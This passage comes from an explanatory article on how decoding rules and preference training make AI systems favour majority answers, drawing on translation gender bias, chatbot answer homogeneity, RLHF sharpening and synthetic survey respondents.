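The most probable candidate is a clumsy literal translation that shares only the word "The" with the other two. "The meeting is cancelled" shares three words with "The meeting is off", so it scores 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.64, the highest of the three. The words shared by the two sensible translations raise both their scores, although neither is the most probable.

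In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Eikema and Aziz point out that the usual rule, choosing the most likely translation, is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding. If similarity is 1 for identical sentences and 0 for all others, each candidate's score is its probability. The usual rule therefore treats a translation that differs by one word as no better than nonsense, much as the 50 per cent threshold treats a missed tornado as no worse than a false alarm.

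A real model can produce too many sentences to list, so Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples and output the one that was, on average, most similar to the others. The scores below are for the 2020 test sentences and use METEOR, an automatic measure of translation quality. The last column shows the score they would have got by using the human translation to pick the best of the same 30 samples.

| Direction | One sample | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of 30 samples |
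|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 20.5 | 34.9 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| German to English | 26.6 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| English to Nepali | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nepali to English | 12.8 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Sinhala to English | 13.7 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

The rule recovered much of the quality that plain sampling loses, but it beat beam search only in translations into Nepali and Sinhala. The test was also slightly biased towards the rule, because METEOR was both the similarity measure and the final score. In the 2021 study, results kept improving as the number of samples grew, with no equivalent of the beam search curse. The method is slow, however, needing about 164,000 comparisons per sentence with 405 samples. Comparing each of 1,005 candidates with only 100 samples reduced this to about 100,000 and gave better results.

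Minimum Bayes risk decoding protects against outlier translations, but it doesn't restore a minority pronoun. Suppose the possible translations are ten words long and differ only in the pronoun, with "he" at 65 per cent and "she" at 35. If the score is the expected share of matching words, the "he" version scores 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.965, and the "she" version scores 0.935. The rule outputs "he" every time, as greedy decoding would.

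### When the source states the gender

Some lost instances of "she" are mistakes because the source text shows that the person is a woman. Researchers often test for these with WinoMT, a set of English sentences such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books". English nouns like "librarian" have no gender, but Italian requires "la bibliotecaria" for a woman and "il bibliotecario" for a man, so the correct translation depends on the pronoun.

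Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, improved the results by changing only how the program searches. The program first translates the sentence as usual, then lists versions of that translation with different genders, such as "la médica" for "el médico", and computes their probabilities with the same model. A language model then works out whom the English pronoun refers to, and the program chooses the version whose grammar agrees with the pronoun. If several versions agree equally well, it takes the most probable one.

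The table shows the share of WinoMT sentences with the right gender when the program kept up to 20 candidates.

| Candidates and rule | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search, most probable | 59.0% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Gendered versions, most probable | 59.0% | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| Ordinary beam search, best agreement | 72.9% | 60.2% | 57.8% |
| Gendered versions, best agreement | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |

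A more varied list of candidate translations had almost no effect as long as the program still output the most probable one. As with the lists of plant species, the gain came from selecting with extra information, in this case a separate check on the pronoun. BLEU scores on ordinary test sentences changed by half a point at most, and the translation model did not need retraining.

The method can also use information from outside the sentence. One test sentence is about a politician called Calderon, "who had led polls before election day". German needs a masculine or feminine word for "who", and the model's first choice was masculine. Once earlier sentences established that Calderon took feminine forms, the program chose the second candidate on the list, which differed from the first only in gender.

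### When the source leaves the gender open

Checking pronouns can't help when the translation has none. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) labelled every person in a collection of English sentences as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then labelled the gender of the matching words in Italian translations. Many of the ambiguous people stayed ambiguous, because Italian often drops the pronoun. When a translation did give them a gender, it was usually masculine. TowerInstruct, a language model adapted for translation, made 215 of them masculine and 35 feminine. mBART, an older type of translation model, made 221 masculine and 29 feminine.

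These counts don't show how skewed the models' probabilities are. Rescigno and colleagues ran TowerInstruct at a temperature of 0.2, which exaggerates any preference. If all 250 cases had the same odds and the model chose the gender in a single step, it would produce 86 per cent masculine output from an underlying masculine probability of only 59 per cent. Real cases vary, so the true average could be well above or below this. The researchers leave higher temperatures to future work.

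A higher temperature would give more feminine forms, but it could make translations inconsistent. Even at a temperature of 0.2, TowerInstruct translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with a feminine word for "dry" and a masculine one for "nice", although both describe the same person. Sampling each person's gender once and keeping it throughout the text would avoid this.

Basque is a stricter test because even its pronouns have no gender. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) translated 1,827 Basque sentences about people's occupations into Spanish and French with 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate. They compared the results with official figures on who does each job in the Basque Country.

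All the systems overused masculine forms. Women make up 96.5 per cent of the region's housekeepers, but masculine forms of the word appeared more than 20 times as often in the translations as men's share of the job would imply. The ratio is so high partly because few housekeepers are men. Choosing the gender by coin toss would give a ratio of 14, but the systems did considerably worse. They also mostly used masculine forms for receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers, who are mostly women. Nurses were the only group that several systems consistently made feminine.

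The translations followed the job statistics to some extent. The correlation between the share of feminine translations for a job and the share of women in that job was 0.49 for GPT-5 in Spanish, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. Murillo and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, for Claude and several other models so that others could repeat the test. They acknowledge that this hides the variation ordinary users see.

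Translations can also be judged by grammatical convention instead of job statistics. Spanish and French use the masculine when the gender is unknown, so a masculine job title in Spanish may not imply that the person is a man, whereas "he" in an English translation from Turkish does. A translator who followed the masculine convention would fail the Basque test, and one who matched the statistics would still be guessing each person's gender.

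### Instruction tuning and the masculine default

Most translation systems now build on large language models, which developers often adapt by instruction tuning, or further training on examples of requests with good responses. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) measured how this tuning changes the tendency to default to the masculine. They replaced "he" and "she" in the WinoMT sentences with "they" and counted how often the Italian translation made the person masculine. The share was 85.3 per cent for Llama 2, a general language model, and 85.6 per cent after further training on translated and other text. It fell to 75.2 per cent after instruction tuning, which produced TowerInstruct.

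Tuning brought an improvement but also redistributed some of the mistakes. When the English sentence did state the gender, accuracy rose from 23.3 to 52.0 per cent for women but fell from 80.8 to 72.9 per cent for men.

A follow-up, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026), by Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, extended the test to Spanish, French and German and to newer models. It also used 1,582 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use "he" or "she". A pair counted as correct only if both translations had the right gender. The ranges in the table cover the four languages.

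| Model | Pairs right | Masculine when the source says "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13–20% | 81–87% |
| TowerInstruct (tuned from Llama 2) | 33–47% | 73–78% |
| Gemma 2 | 10–24% | 84–87% |
| GemmaX2 (tuned from Gemma 2) | 43–72% | 69–78% |
| TowerPlus (tuned from Gemma 2) | 64–87% | 89–93% |

TowerPlus was the best at following "he" and "she" but also had the strongest masculine default. Tuning therefore doesn't reliably weaken the default, and a model can learn to use a gender clue without becoming more balanced when there is none.

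Manna and colleagues found a possible explanation in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Switching off up to 20 of the heads that drew most on the pronoun disrupted the feminine forms but left the masculine ones almost unchanged. This is consistent with a model that produces the masculine unless "she" overrides it.

These models have seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but larger models make similar mistakes. In July 2026, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" into Italian as the feminine "la governante" whether the sentence referred to the housekeeper as "she" or "he".

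The figures for the masculine default count outputs, so they combine any skew in the model's probabilities with the effect of choosing the likelier form. Separating the two by subtraction, as with the voter files, would require the model's probability for each gender in sentences that don't specify one. If tuning has already moved nearly all the probability to the masculine, a form of mode collapse, sampling would produce few feminine forms.

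### Feminine and masculine translations side by side

Since December 2018, Google Translate has shown both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", instead of choosing one. The feature first covered sentences from Turkish into English and single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

*Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes the original method for sentences. A classifier first decided whether the Turkish text left the gender open, as about one query in ten did. The translation model then produced a feminine and a masculine version, each prompted by a marker at the start of the source text. The system showed both versions only if they differed in gender alone. If one had "really" where the other had "actually", the user saw a single default translation. The system showed a pair for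 only around 60 per cent of the queries that should have had one.

*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes the 2020 replacement, which translates the sentence once. If the translation is gendered and the source is not, a second model rewrites the translation in the other gender and keeps the rest of the wording the same. To train the rewriter, engineers swapped the pronouns in millions of English sentences. Because "her" can become either "him" or "his", a language model picked the version that read best.

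Johnson measured how much the new system reduced gender choices that the source didn't support. The reduction was at least 90 per cent for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian into English. For Turkish it was 95 per cent, up from 60 per cent under the old method. When the system showed a pair of translations, it was right to do so 97 per cent of the time.

According to Google's help page, the feature covers single words in several languages, and short phrases and sentences in fewer. It shows the feminine and masculine versions in alphabetical order of their labels, so in English the feminine version comes first whichever is more probable. Saving one version automatically saves both. The page describes only these two versions, although Google was already considering non-binary translations in 2018.

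Google Translate is also moving away from single answers in other ways. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) announced in February 2026 that it would offer alternative translations with advice on when to use each. The examples concern idioms and tone, not gender. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* reports that the feature started in the app in the United States and India. In April, Google explained that users can also supply context themselves and receive alternatives. A user could, for example, specify that the doctor is a woman, which the Turkish sentence does not indicate.

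Both remedies need a reader who knows the person and has time to choose. A company that translates thousands of product reviews automatically has no such reader. The number of possible combinations also doubles with each person of unstated gender, so a text that mentions ten such people has 1,024. For long texts, a program could ask about each person once, or use wording that leaves the gender open where the target language allows it, as English does with "they".

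## Chatbot answers to open-ended questions

The translation programs that dropped "she" searched for the most probable sentence. Chatbots normally sample instead, so a common minority answer should appear about as often as its probability implies. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, however, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, and it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile".

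When a chatbot answers an open-ended question, the model puts almost all its probability on a few answers, so even random draws give little variety. Researchers call this mode collapse. Someone who asks once for a city gets a good answer and can't tell that anything is missing. The lack of variety becomes noticeable when one person asks for fifty ideas, or when a million people each ask for one.

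### Fifty answers to the same question

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this using questions that people had asked GPT-4. From 37,426 questions, they selected 26,070 with no single right answer, such as requests for a story or a slogan. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these questions and describe 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The software used top-p sampling, drawing each word only from the most probable words that together held 90 per cent of the probability.

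To compare two answers, the researchers used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculated how similar the lists were. Texts with nearly the same content score close to 1. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a question was above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, made by different companies, reached 0.82. For a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote an identical motto: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The researchers also pooled all 1,250 answers to each question from the 25 models and looked for the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight different models. Asking several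 chatbots therefore adds less variety than one might expect.

### How much of the similarity is collapse?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed these results and found them weaker than they looked. They began with the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the answers and seen two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2 per cent used a river and only 3.3 per cent used weaving. Among 750 new answers from 15 other models, 80.5 per cent used a river, and the others included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles.

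The models favor one metaphor but give some probability to a long tail of others, so a different prompt or decision rule might bring out the rarer ones. If the models could produce only two metaphors, adding a third would require retraining.

The similarity scale is also less informative than it appears, because two answers to the same question share a topic, a length and a style even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. The figure of eight models is ambiguous too, since it would be one if the models were completely separate and about 22 if nobody could tell them apart.

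The biggest gap is that nobody has measured how much people's answers to these questions vary. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and if 80 per cent of people would also choose it, a model that chooses it 80 per cent of the time has the right distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected language models wrote most of the replies. The answers to the request for a random city are a clearer failure, because the request implies how they should be spread.

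The problem persists in newer models. Across the 15 models in the reanalysis, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity within a model was still 0.805 over 12 topics.

### How training turns 60 to 40 into 98 to 2

Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, can build the top choice into the probabilities. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that reproduces their choices:

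share of people who prefer answer 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If 60 per cent prefer the first answer, exp(r₁) is 1.5 times exp(r₂). Training then adjusts the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Steck used to compare a recommendation list with a user's history. The probabilities that maximise this total are:

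new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β), divided by the sum of the same product over all answers

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and people prefer the first by 60 to 40.

| Penalty weight β | Factor by which the first answer's odds grow | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.5² = 2.25 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 | 98% | 2% |
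| No penalty | Unlimited | 100% | 0% |

At a weight β of 1, the model's answers match people's preferences. At 0.1, the answer that 40 per cent of people prefer almost disappears, even though the reward model captures people's preferences exactly. The weight has the same effect here as a sampling temperature, because dividing the reward by β raises each preference share to the power 1/β. Ordinary sampling from the model trained at 0.1 is therefore like sampling from the 60/40 distribution at a temperature of 0.1, which almost always gives the more popular answer.

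Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave an early analysis of this training in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They point out that without the penalty, even a 51 to 49 preference produces a model that only ever gives the majority's answer. They also describe "preference collapse", in which the minority's preference vanishes despite the penalty because the original model is lopsided. For example, if that model gives two answers probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent and people prefer the second by 60 to 40, training at a weight of 1 leaves the split at about 98.5 to 1.5.

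In tests on two small models, the original model's probabilities for a pair of answers were often lopsided. Answer length may be one reason, because each extra word multiplies an answer's probability by another number below 1, as in machine translation. Stopping training early reduces the distortion, but the formula still has the wrong target.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers, so that the best solution reproduces the reward model's shares regardless of the original model. The first version of this method produced nonsense in one of the two models. They then applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the original model. This cut the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29 per cent in one model and 41 per cent in the other.

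An answer can also earn a higher reward for reasons other than quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters systematically prefer familiar text. If two jokes are equally funny but 55 per cent of raters choose the more familiar one, training at a weight of 0.1 gives that joke 88 per cent of the probability.

Reward models also introduce errors. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed with people much less when comparing answers of similar quality. The formula enlarges any accidental difference in reward between two equally good answers, just as it enlarges a real one. The conversation format also seems to matter. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's text from the assistant's narrow the range of answers, even at high temperatures.

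### Why a higher temperature does not bring variety back

In the two-answer example, a user could undo the training and restore the 60/40 split by sampling at a temperature of 10. At each step, real models choose among tens of thousands of words, most of which make no sense in context. Suppose one good word has 98 per cent of the probability, nine other good words have 0.1 per cent each, and 11,000 unsuitable words share the remaining 1.1 per cent.

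| Temperature | Favourite word | Nine other good words | Unsuitable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 4% | 51% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% | 90% |

The higher temperature takes probability from the favourite, but nearly all of it goes to nonsense, because there are so many unsuitable words.

Filters that discard words below some cut-off are supposed to prevent this. In this example, top-p sampling at 90 per cent would keep only the most likely word at a temperature of 1. Another filter, min-p, drops every word with less than a set fraction of the most likely word's probability. With the fraction set to a tenth, it would still keep only the most likely word at a temperature of 2. When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p with these settings, 61 per cent of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Keeping the ten most likely words would work in the example, but only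 because there are ten good words and they rank first.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 14 models and found that neither condition can be relied on. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had begun a very short story with the word "In". The researchers forced it to continue with each of many possible next pieces of text, then had another model judge the results. The most likely option led to "In 2045". The option ranked 201st gave a good story set in "Obsidian City", the 208th gave "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", and the 10,002nd gave another good story, set in "Eco-Station 42". Any cut-off that includes the last of these also includes thousands of higher-ranked options, many of them bad. The judge matched human labels about 81 per cent of the time, so individual verdicts are uncertain.

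These losses multiply over the length of an answer. If a cut-off strict enough to exclude nonsense also excludes a fifth of the good continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11 per cent of good answers can still appear (0.8¹⁰). Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that when many steps have such a trade-off, the share of good answers that can still appear shrinks exponentially. Larger models were only slightly better than smaller models at ranking good words.

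To see how much variety the filters miss, the researchers let a model sample the first two steps of each answer only from words that the judge had approved. They compared this with the usual rules, each at its best setting that kept at least 80 per cent of answers valid. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers differed from one another by an average of 0.40 with the approved words, 0.33 with a fixed number of the most likely words, 0.29 with min-p and 0.25 with top-p or no filter. Results varied widely between tests, so these gaps are only suggestive.

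When the researchers asked a Llama model for a random US state, software given the number of valid options at each step, but not which ones they were, could produce every state equally often without errors. The model ranked the states above everything else, but the usual selection rules could not identify where the valid options ended.

### Asking for several answers at once

A user can avoid the word-by-word problem by asking for a list, because the model can make each answer different from the ones it has already written. Zhang and colleagues' technique, Verbalized Sampling, also asks for each answer's probability and needs no retraining. VentureBeat's *Researchers find adding this one simple sentence to prompts makes AI models* quotes a version of the prompt, which asks for five answers "sampled from the full distribution". For creative writing, Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times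 as much variety as with an ordinary request, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

The probabilities may not contribute much. The model writes them as part of its answer, and they need not match the probabilities it computes for each word. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers in a list, or worse. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the range of answers with the plain list request and 77.6 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 per cent.

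Rewording a request for a single answer has a more limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models with five rewordings, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised the measured variety. With the poet prompt, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers whose idea could be identified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the answers became harder to classify. The researchers did not test whether quality suffered.

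### Planning with dice

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, take the random choice away from the model altogether. Their method, named after vending machines that dispense random toys, works in these steps for a chat question:

1. The model names four decisions that will shape the answer. For a story, these might include the setting and the narrator.
2. For the first decision, it lists at least 24 distinct options, and ordinary software picks one at random, with equal chances.
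3. It does the same for each remaining decision, taking the earlier picks into account. A story set in ancient Rome leads to options, such as gladiators, that a general list might never include.
4. The model lists eight complete plans that fit all the picks, the software draws one, and the model writes the answer.

With 24 options at each of four steps, there are more than 330,000 possible paths, far more than a model could list in one reply. The dice matter because models are bad at choosing at random. When Claude Opus 4.8 picked from its own lists instead, it favoured options near the middle, and variety on chat questions fell by half. With the dice, the method worked almost as well under greedy decoding, where the model has no randomness of its own. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, greedy decoding lowered the method's variety score only from 10.1 to 9.6, but lowered the score for list prompts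 from 7.6 to 4.7.

### Comparing the methods at equal quality

Nonsense answers can look very varied, so Geng and colleagues filtered answers by quality. For each question and model, they used a language model to measure the average quality of ordinary answers, and counted an answer towards variety only if its quality was above 95 per cent of that average. They scored variety as an effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all the answers are identical and equals the number of answers if they have nothing in common.

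The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, with 256 answers per question.

| Method | Source of variety | Chat: variety | Chat: answers that pass | Stories: variety | Stories: answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Random draws of words | 1.8 | 95% | 5.5 | 80% |
| Random text in the prompt | A meaningless string | 2.9 | 98% | 6.1 | 97% |
| Verbalized Sampling | A list with probabilities | 4.1 | 95% | 6.9 | 47% |
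| Random persona | An invented author | 5.5 | 94% | 8.4 | 84% |
| List prompt | A plain list | 7.9 | 89% | 5.7 | 19% |
| Gacha Decoding | Dice at each decision | 13.1 | 80% | 11.8 | 98% |

GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern on chat questions, with 1.9 for ordinary sampling, 5.1 for Verbalized Sampling, 7.2 for list prompts and 9.9 for Gacha Decoding. List prompts again beat Verbalized Sampling. Geng and colleagues suggest that they got a different result from Zhang and colleagues because they tuned the length of the lists and generated many more answers.

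The score for chat uses the same kind of similarity measure that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Two answers with different ideas and a similarity of 0.7 would count as only about 1.5 different answers, so the score of 1.8 doesn't mean that the model had fewer than two ideas. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the absolute numbers.

The filter also excludes bad answers from the variety score, but users still get them. One in five of Gacha Decoding's chat answers failed the filter, compared with one in 20 under ordinary sampling. Gacha Decoding also needs seven model calls for each chat answer, while a list prompt produces several answers in one call. Geng and colleagues report that 55 of their answers covered as wide a range as 256 from list prompts, but this comparison doesn't account for the computation used.

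Models often become less varied as they become more capable. Across five Qwen models of increasing skill at following instructions, the variety of answers tended to fall in ordinary chat but rose with Gacha Decoding. It rose because the method depends on how well a model can list distinct options and carry out a plan, and better assistants do both well.

### Training for spread

A prompt works only if someone adds it to each request, so other researchers try to correct the model's probabilities. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, such as poems in a given form, draws from a random distribution and the differing judgments of individual people. Each training text describes a task and then gives several examples in random order, and the model learns to predict each example.

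When a model predicts the first example, it has only the description to go on. The penalty is large if it puts all its probability on one output and a different one follows, so it does best by matching its probabilities to how often each output occurs. Later examples train it to adjust those probabilities to what it has seen. In the two-answer case, this training would reward a 60/40 prediction for data split 60 to 40, with no weight that sharpens the prediction.

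Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to raw versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and tested the tuned models on tasks from sources excluded from training. The tuned models gave the actual answers higher probability than the raw models did in 14 of 15 multiple-choice tests. The ordinary assistant versions of Gemma and Qwen were less well calibrated than the raw models in all ten comparisons.

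Accuracy scores may not reveal this damage. In one test on Gemma, the top choices of the assistant version and the tuned version were each right about 40 per cent of the time. But the assistant version typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 2 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the tuned version. The assistant version gave its top choice nearly all the probability even when that choice was wrong.

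To hold quality constant, the researchers used 22 tasks where a program can check whether an answer is valid, and counted the distinct valid answers among 100 samples. A model that writes the same correct answer 100 times scores 1, and one that writes 100 different answers, 30 of them valid, scores 30. They report that tuned models often covered more of the possible answers than either the raw or the assistant versions. The training uses descriptions and examples instead of conversations and is not meant to produce a chatbot, so a developer who wanted a varied assistant would still have to combine it with conversational training.

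Two methods from autumn 2026 try to control which kind of answer a model gives. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special markers that each stand for a different kind of answer, so that changing the marker changes the answer. It evaluates the results on quality and variety together. *PRISM* (2026) gives the model a signal that selects among several correct kinds of answer.

### When concentration is useful

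Someone who asks for the boiling point of water wants the same answer every time, and post-training is good at producing such answers. Sorensen and colleagues found that it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons on general tests of ability and lowered it in only two. On tasks where the model had to adapt to varied human judgments or an unfamiliar distribution, post-training lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. The same training can therefore make a model better at arithmetic and worse at brainstorming.

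Even problems with one right answer can require varied attempts, because making many attempts raises the chance that at least one is right only if they differ. *PRISM* applies this to training on mathematics and programming, where a model learns from the rewards for its own attempts. Once all the attempts follow the same approach, the rewards provide little new information and the model stops improving.

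Varied answers can also be too poor to use. Without the quality filter, GPT-OSS-120B's story lists had a variety score of 10.9, against 6.5 for ordinary sampling. But only 6 per cent of the listed stories passed the filter, and the filtered score was 3.9, against 6.3 for ordinary sampling. Geng and colleagues also sampled that model's stories at a temperature of 5 from the 20 most probable words at each step. Almost none were coherent, and the filtered score was 0.03.

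A varied set of answers can still have the wrong proportions. In the 60/40 example, choosing at random with equal chances would give 50/50, and choosing the same way from a list of 24 metaphors for time would produce the river about 4 per cent of the time. That suits a writer looking for an unusual image, but it would be a poor estimate of how many people think of time as a river. Giving every view in a list of opinions an equal chance would be a similarly poor estimate of how many people hold each one.

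## Language models standing in for survey respondents

Pollsters need to know what share of people hold each view, and some companies now ask a language model instead of people. They give the model a person's traits, such as age, sex, education and region, ask it to answer a questionnaire as that person, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of invented people. This is called silicon sampling, a term Argyle and colleagues coined in 2023, according to the online notes *synthetic respondents*. It appeals because it is cheap. A ten-minute survey of 1,000 real people can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*.

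Some researchers use simulations only to reproduce the totals for a group, such as Republicans aged 30 to 45. Others build a "digital twin" of one real person from that person's traits or earlier survey answers, and predict how that person would answer new questions. In either case, researchers can check the results against a true distribution, because pollsters have asked real people the same questions.

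### An invented poll

Suppose a town has 400 adults of four types, 100 of each, and a pollster asks whether the main street should close to cars.

| Type | For | Against | Not sure | Most likely answer, given to all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, town centre | 55 | 20 | 25 | For |
| Old, town centre | 45 | 30 | 25 | For |
| Young, outskirts | 30 | 45 | 25 | Against |
| Old, outskirts | 20 | 55 | 25 | Against |
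| Total | 150 | 150 | 100 | 200 for, 200 against |

A model that had these exact figures and gave each person the most likely answer for their type would be right for 200 of the 400 people. The other 200 disagree with the most common answer for their type, but the simulation would show every type as unanimous. It would include no one who is unsure, although a quarter of the town is.

The simulation also exaggerates the difference between the two areas. Half of the people in the centre and a quarter of those on the outskirts support the closure, but the simulated shares are 100 per cent and zero. A pollster who gave both areas the town's average of 37.5 per cent would be 12.5 points off in each, while the simulation is 50 points off in the centre and 25 on the outskirts.

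With other figures, choosing only the most likely answer would hide a difference between groups. If 90 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of another supported the closure, both would appear unanimous in the simulation. The totals in the earlier example can also look reassuring, because the simulated town is evenly split between "for" and "against", as the real one is.

### Comparisons with real polls

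In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. The twins did this poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same report, Smith adds that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Both distortions also appear in the invented town.

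*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, gives figures for errors of this kind. Its publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. The simulated results were off by an average of 6.6 points for the whole population and by 10 to 14 points within party groups. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. It may have done well on the first two questions because pollsters ask them constantly and the model had seen many published results.

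Less popular answers often disappear when a language model stands in for survey respondents. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, compared the answers of 2,000 American adults with answers that a model generated from the same people's traits. The full results, in Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, include a chart of options chosen by more than 5 per cent of the people but fewer than 1 per cent of their simulated counterparts.

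Giving a model people's traits is mainly supposed to help it get group differences right. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested this with three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models' answers were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

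Depending on the topic, the models exaggerated differences between groups or compressed them, as when they erased differences in reported access to services. Choosing the most likely answer could cause both errors, since it widens the gap between two groups with different majority answers and removes the gap when the majority answer is the same. It can't be the only cause, because the models also rarely identified which groups differed most, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question.

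### Boxes that nobody ticks

Some survey questions ask people to tick every option that applies. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) studied such questions at the company Minds AI Labs. Each panel had up to 500 simulated people, and the model was given four facts about each, such as gender, age band, region and education.

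Doudkin's main analysis used three questions, two American and one German, with between three and five models for each. Counting each option once for every model that answered the question gives 128 cases. In 66 of them, not one simulated person ticked the option. Many of these options were common among real people:

- Of real Americans, 22.1 per cent said that they had visited an emergency room. In two of the five models' panels, nobody had.
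- Immigration was among the most important issues for 23 per cent of real Germans. In two of the three models' panels, nobody named it.
- No model's panel included anyone who had recently married, had a child or been the victim of a crime, which 2.5 to 3.9 per cent of real Americans reported.

The German question let people choose up to two issues out of 16. In one model's simulated panel, the issues that nobody named accounted for more than half of the choices real Germans made.

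Chance doesn't explain these zeros. The 500 simulated people in a panel had only 57 to 120 different descriptions, because many of them shared all four traits, but even 57 real Americans would include about 13 who had been to an emergency room. A model that picks the likelier option for each box will leave blank every box that fewer than half of the people with a given description would tick.

Doudkin sampled the answers at a temperature of 1, so the software was not choosing only the most likely answer. The models' probabilities were so lopsided that repeated draws from the same description gave nearly the same answer. Post-training, which tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few answers, is a likely cause. The models were also instructed to answer with what was "typical and plausible" for such a person, which encourages the most common answer, but removing that phrase did not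 change the number of empty boxes on the question where Doudkin tried it.

When the same models instead gave each box a probability from 0 to 100, no option averaged zero. That is almost guaranteed, since an average of probabilities is zero only if they all are. The averages were also closer to the real shares, which is better evidence. On the two American questions, the average error fell by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points with every model. On the question about life events, it fell from 8.8–11.8 points to 2.2–5.3 points.

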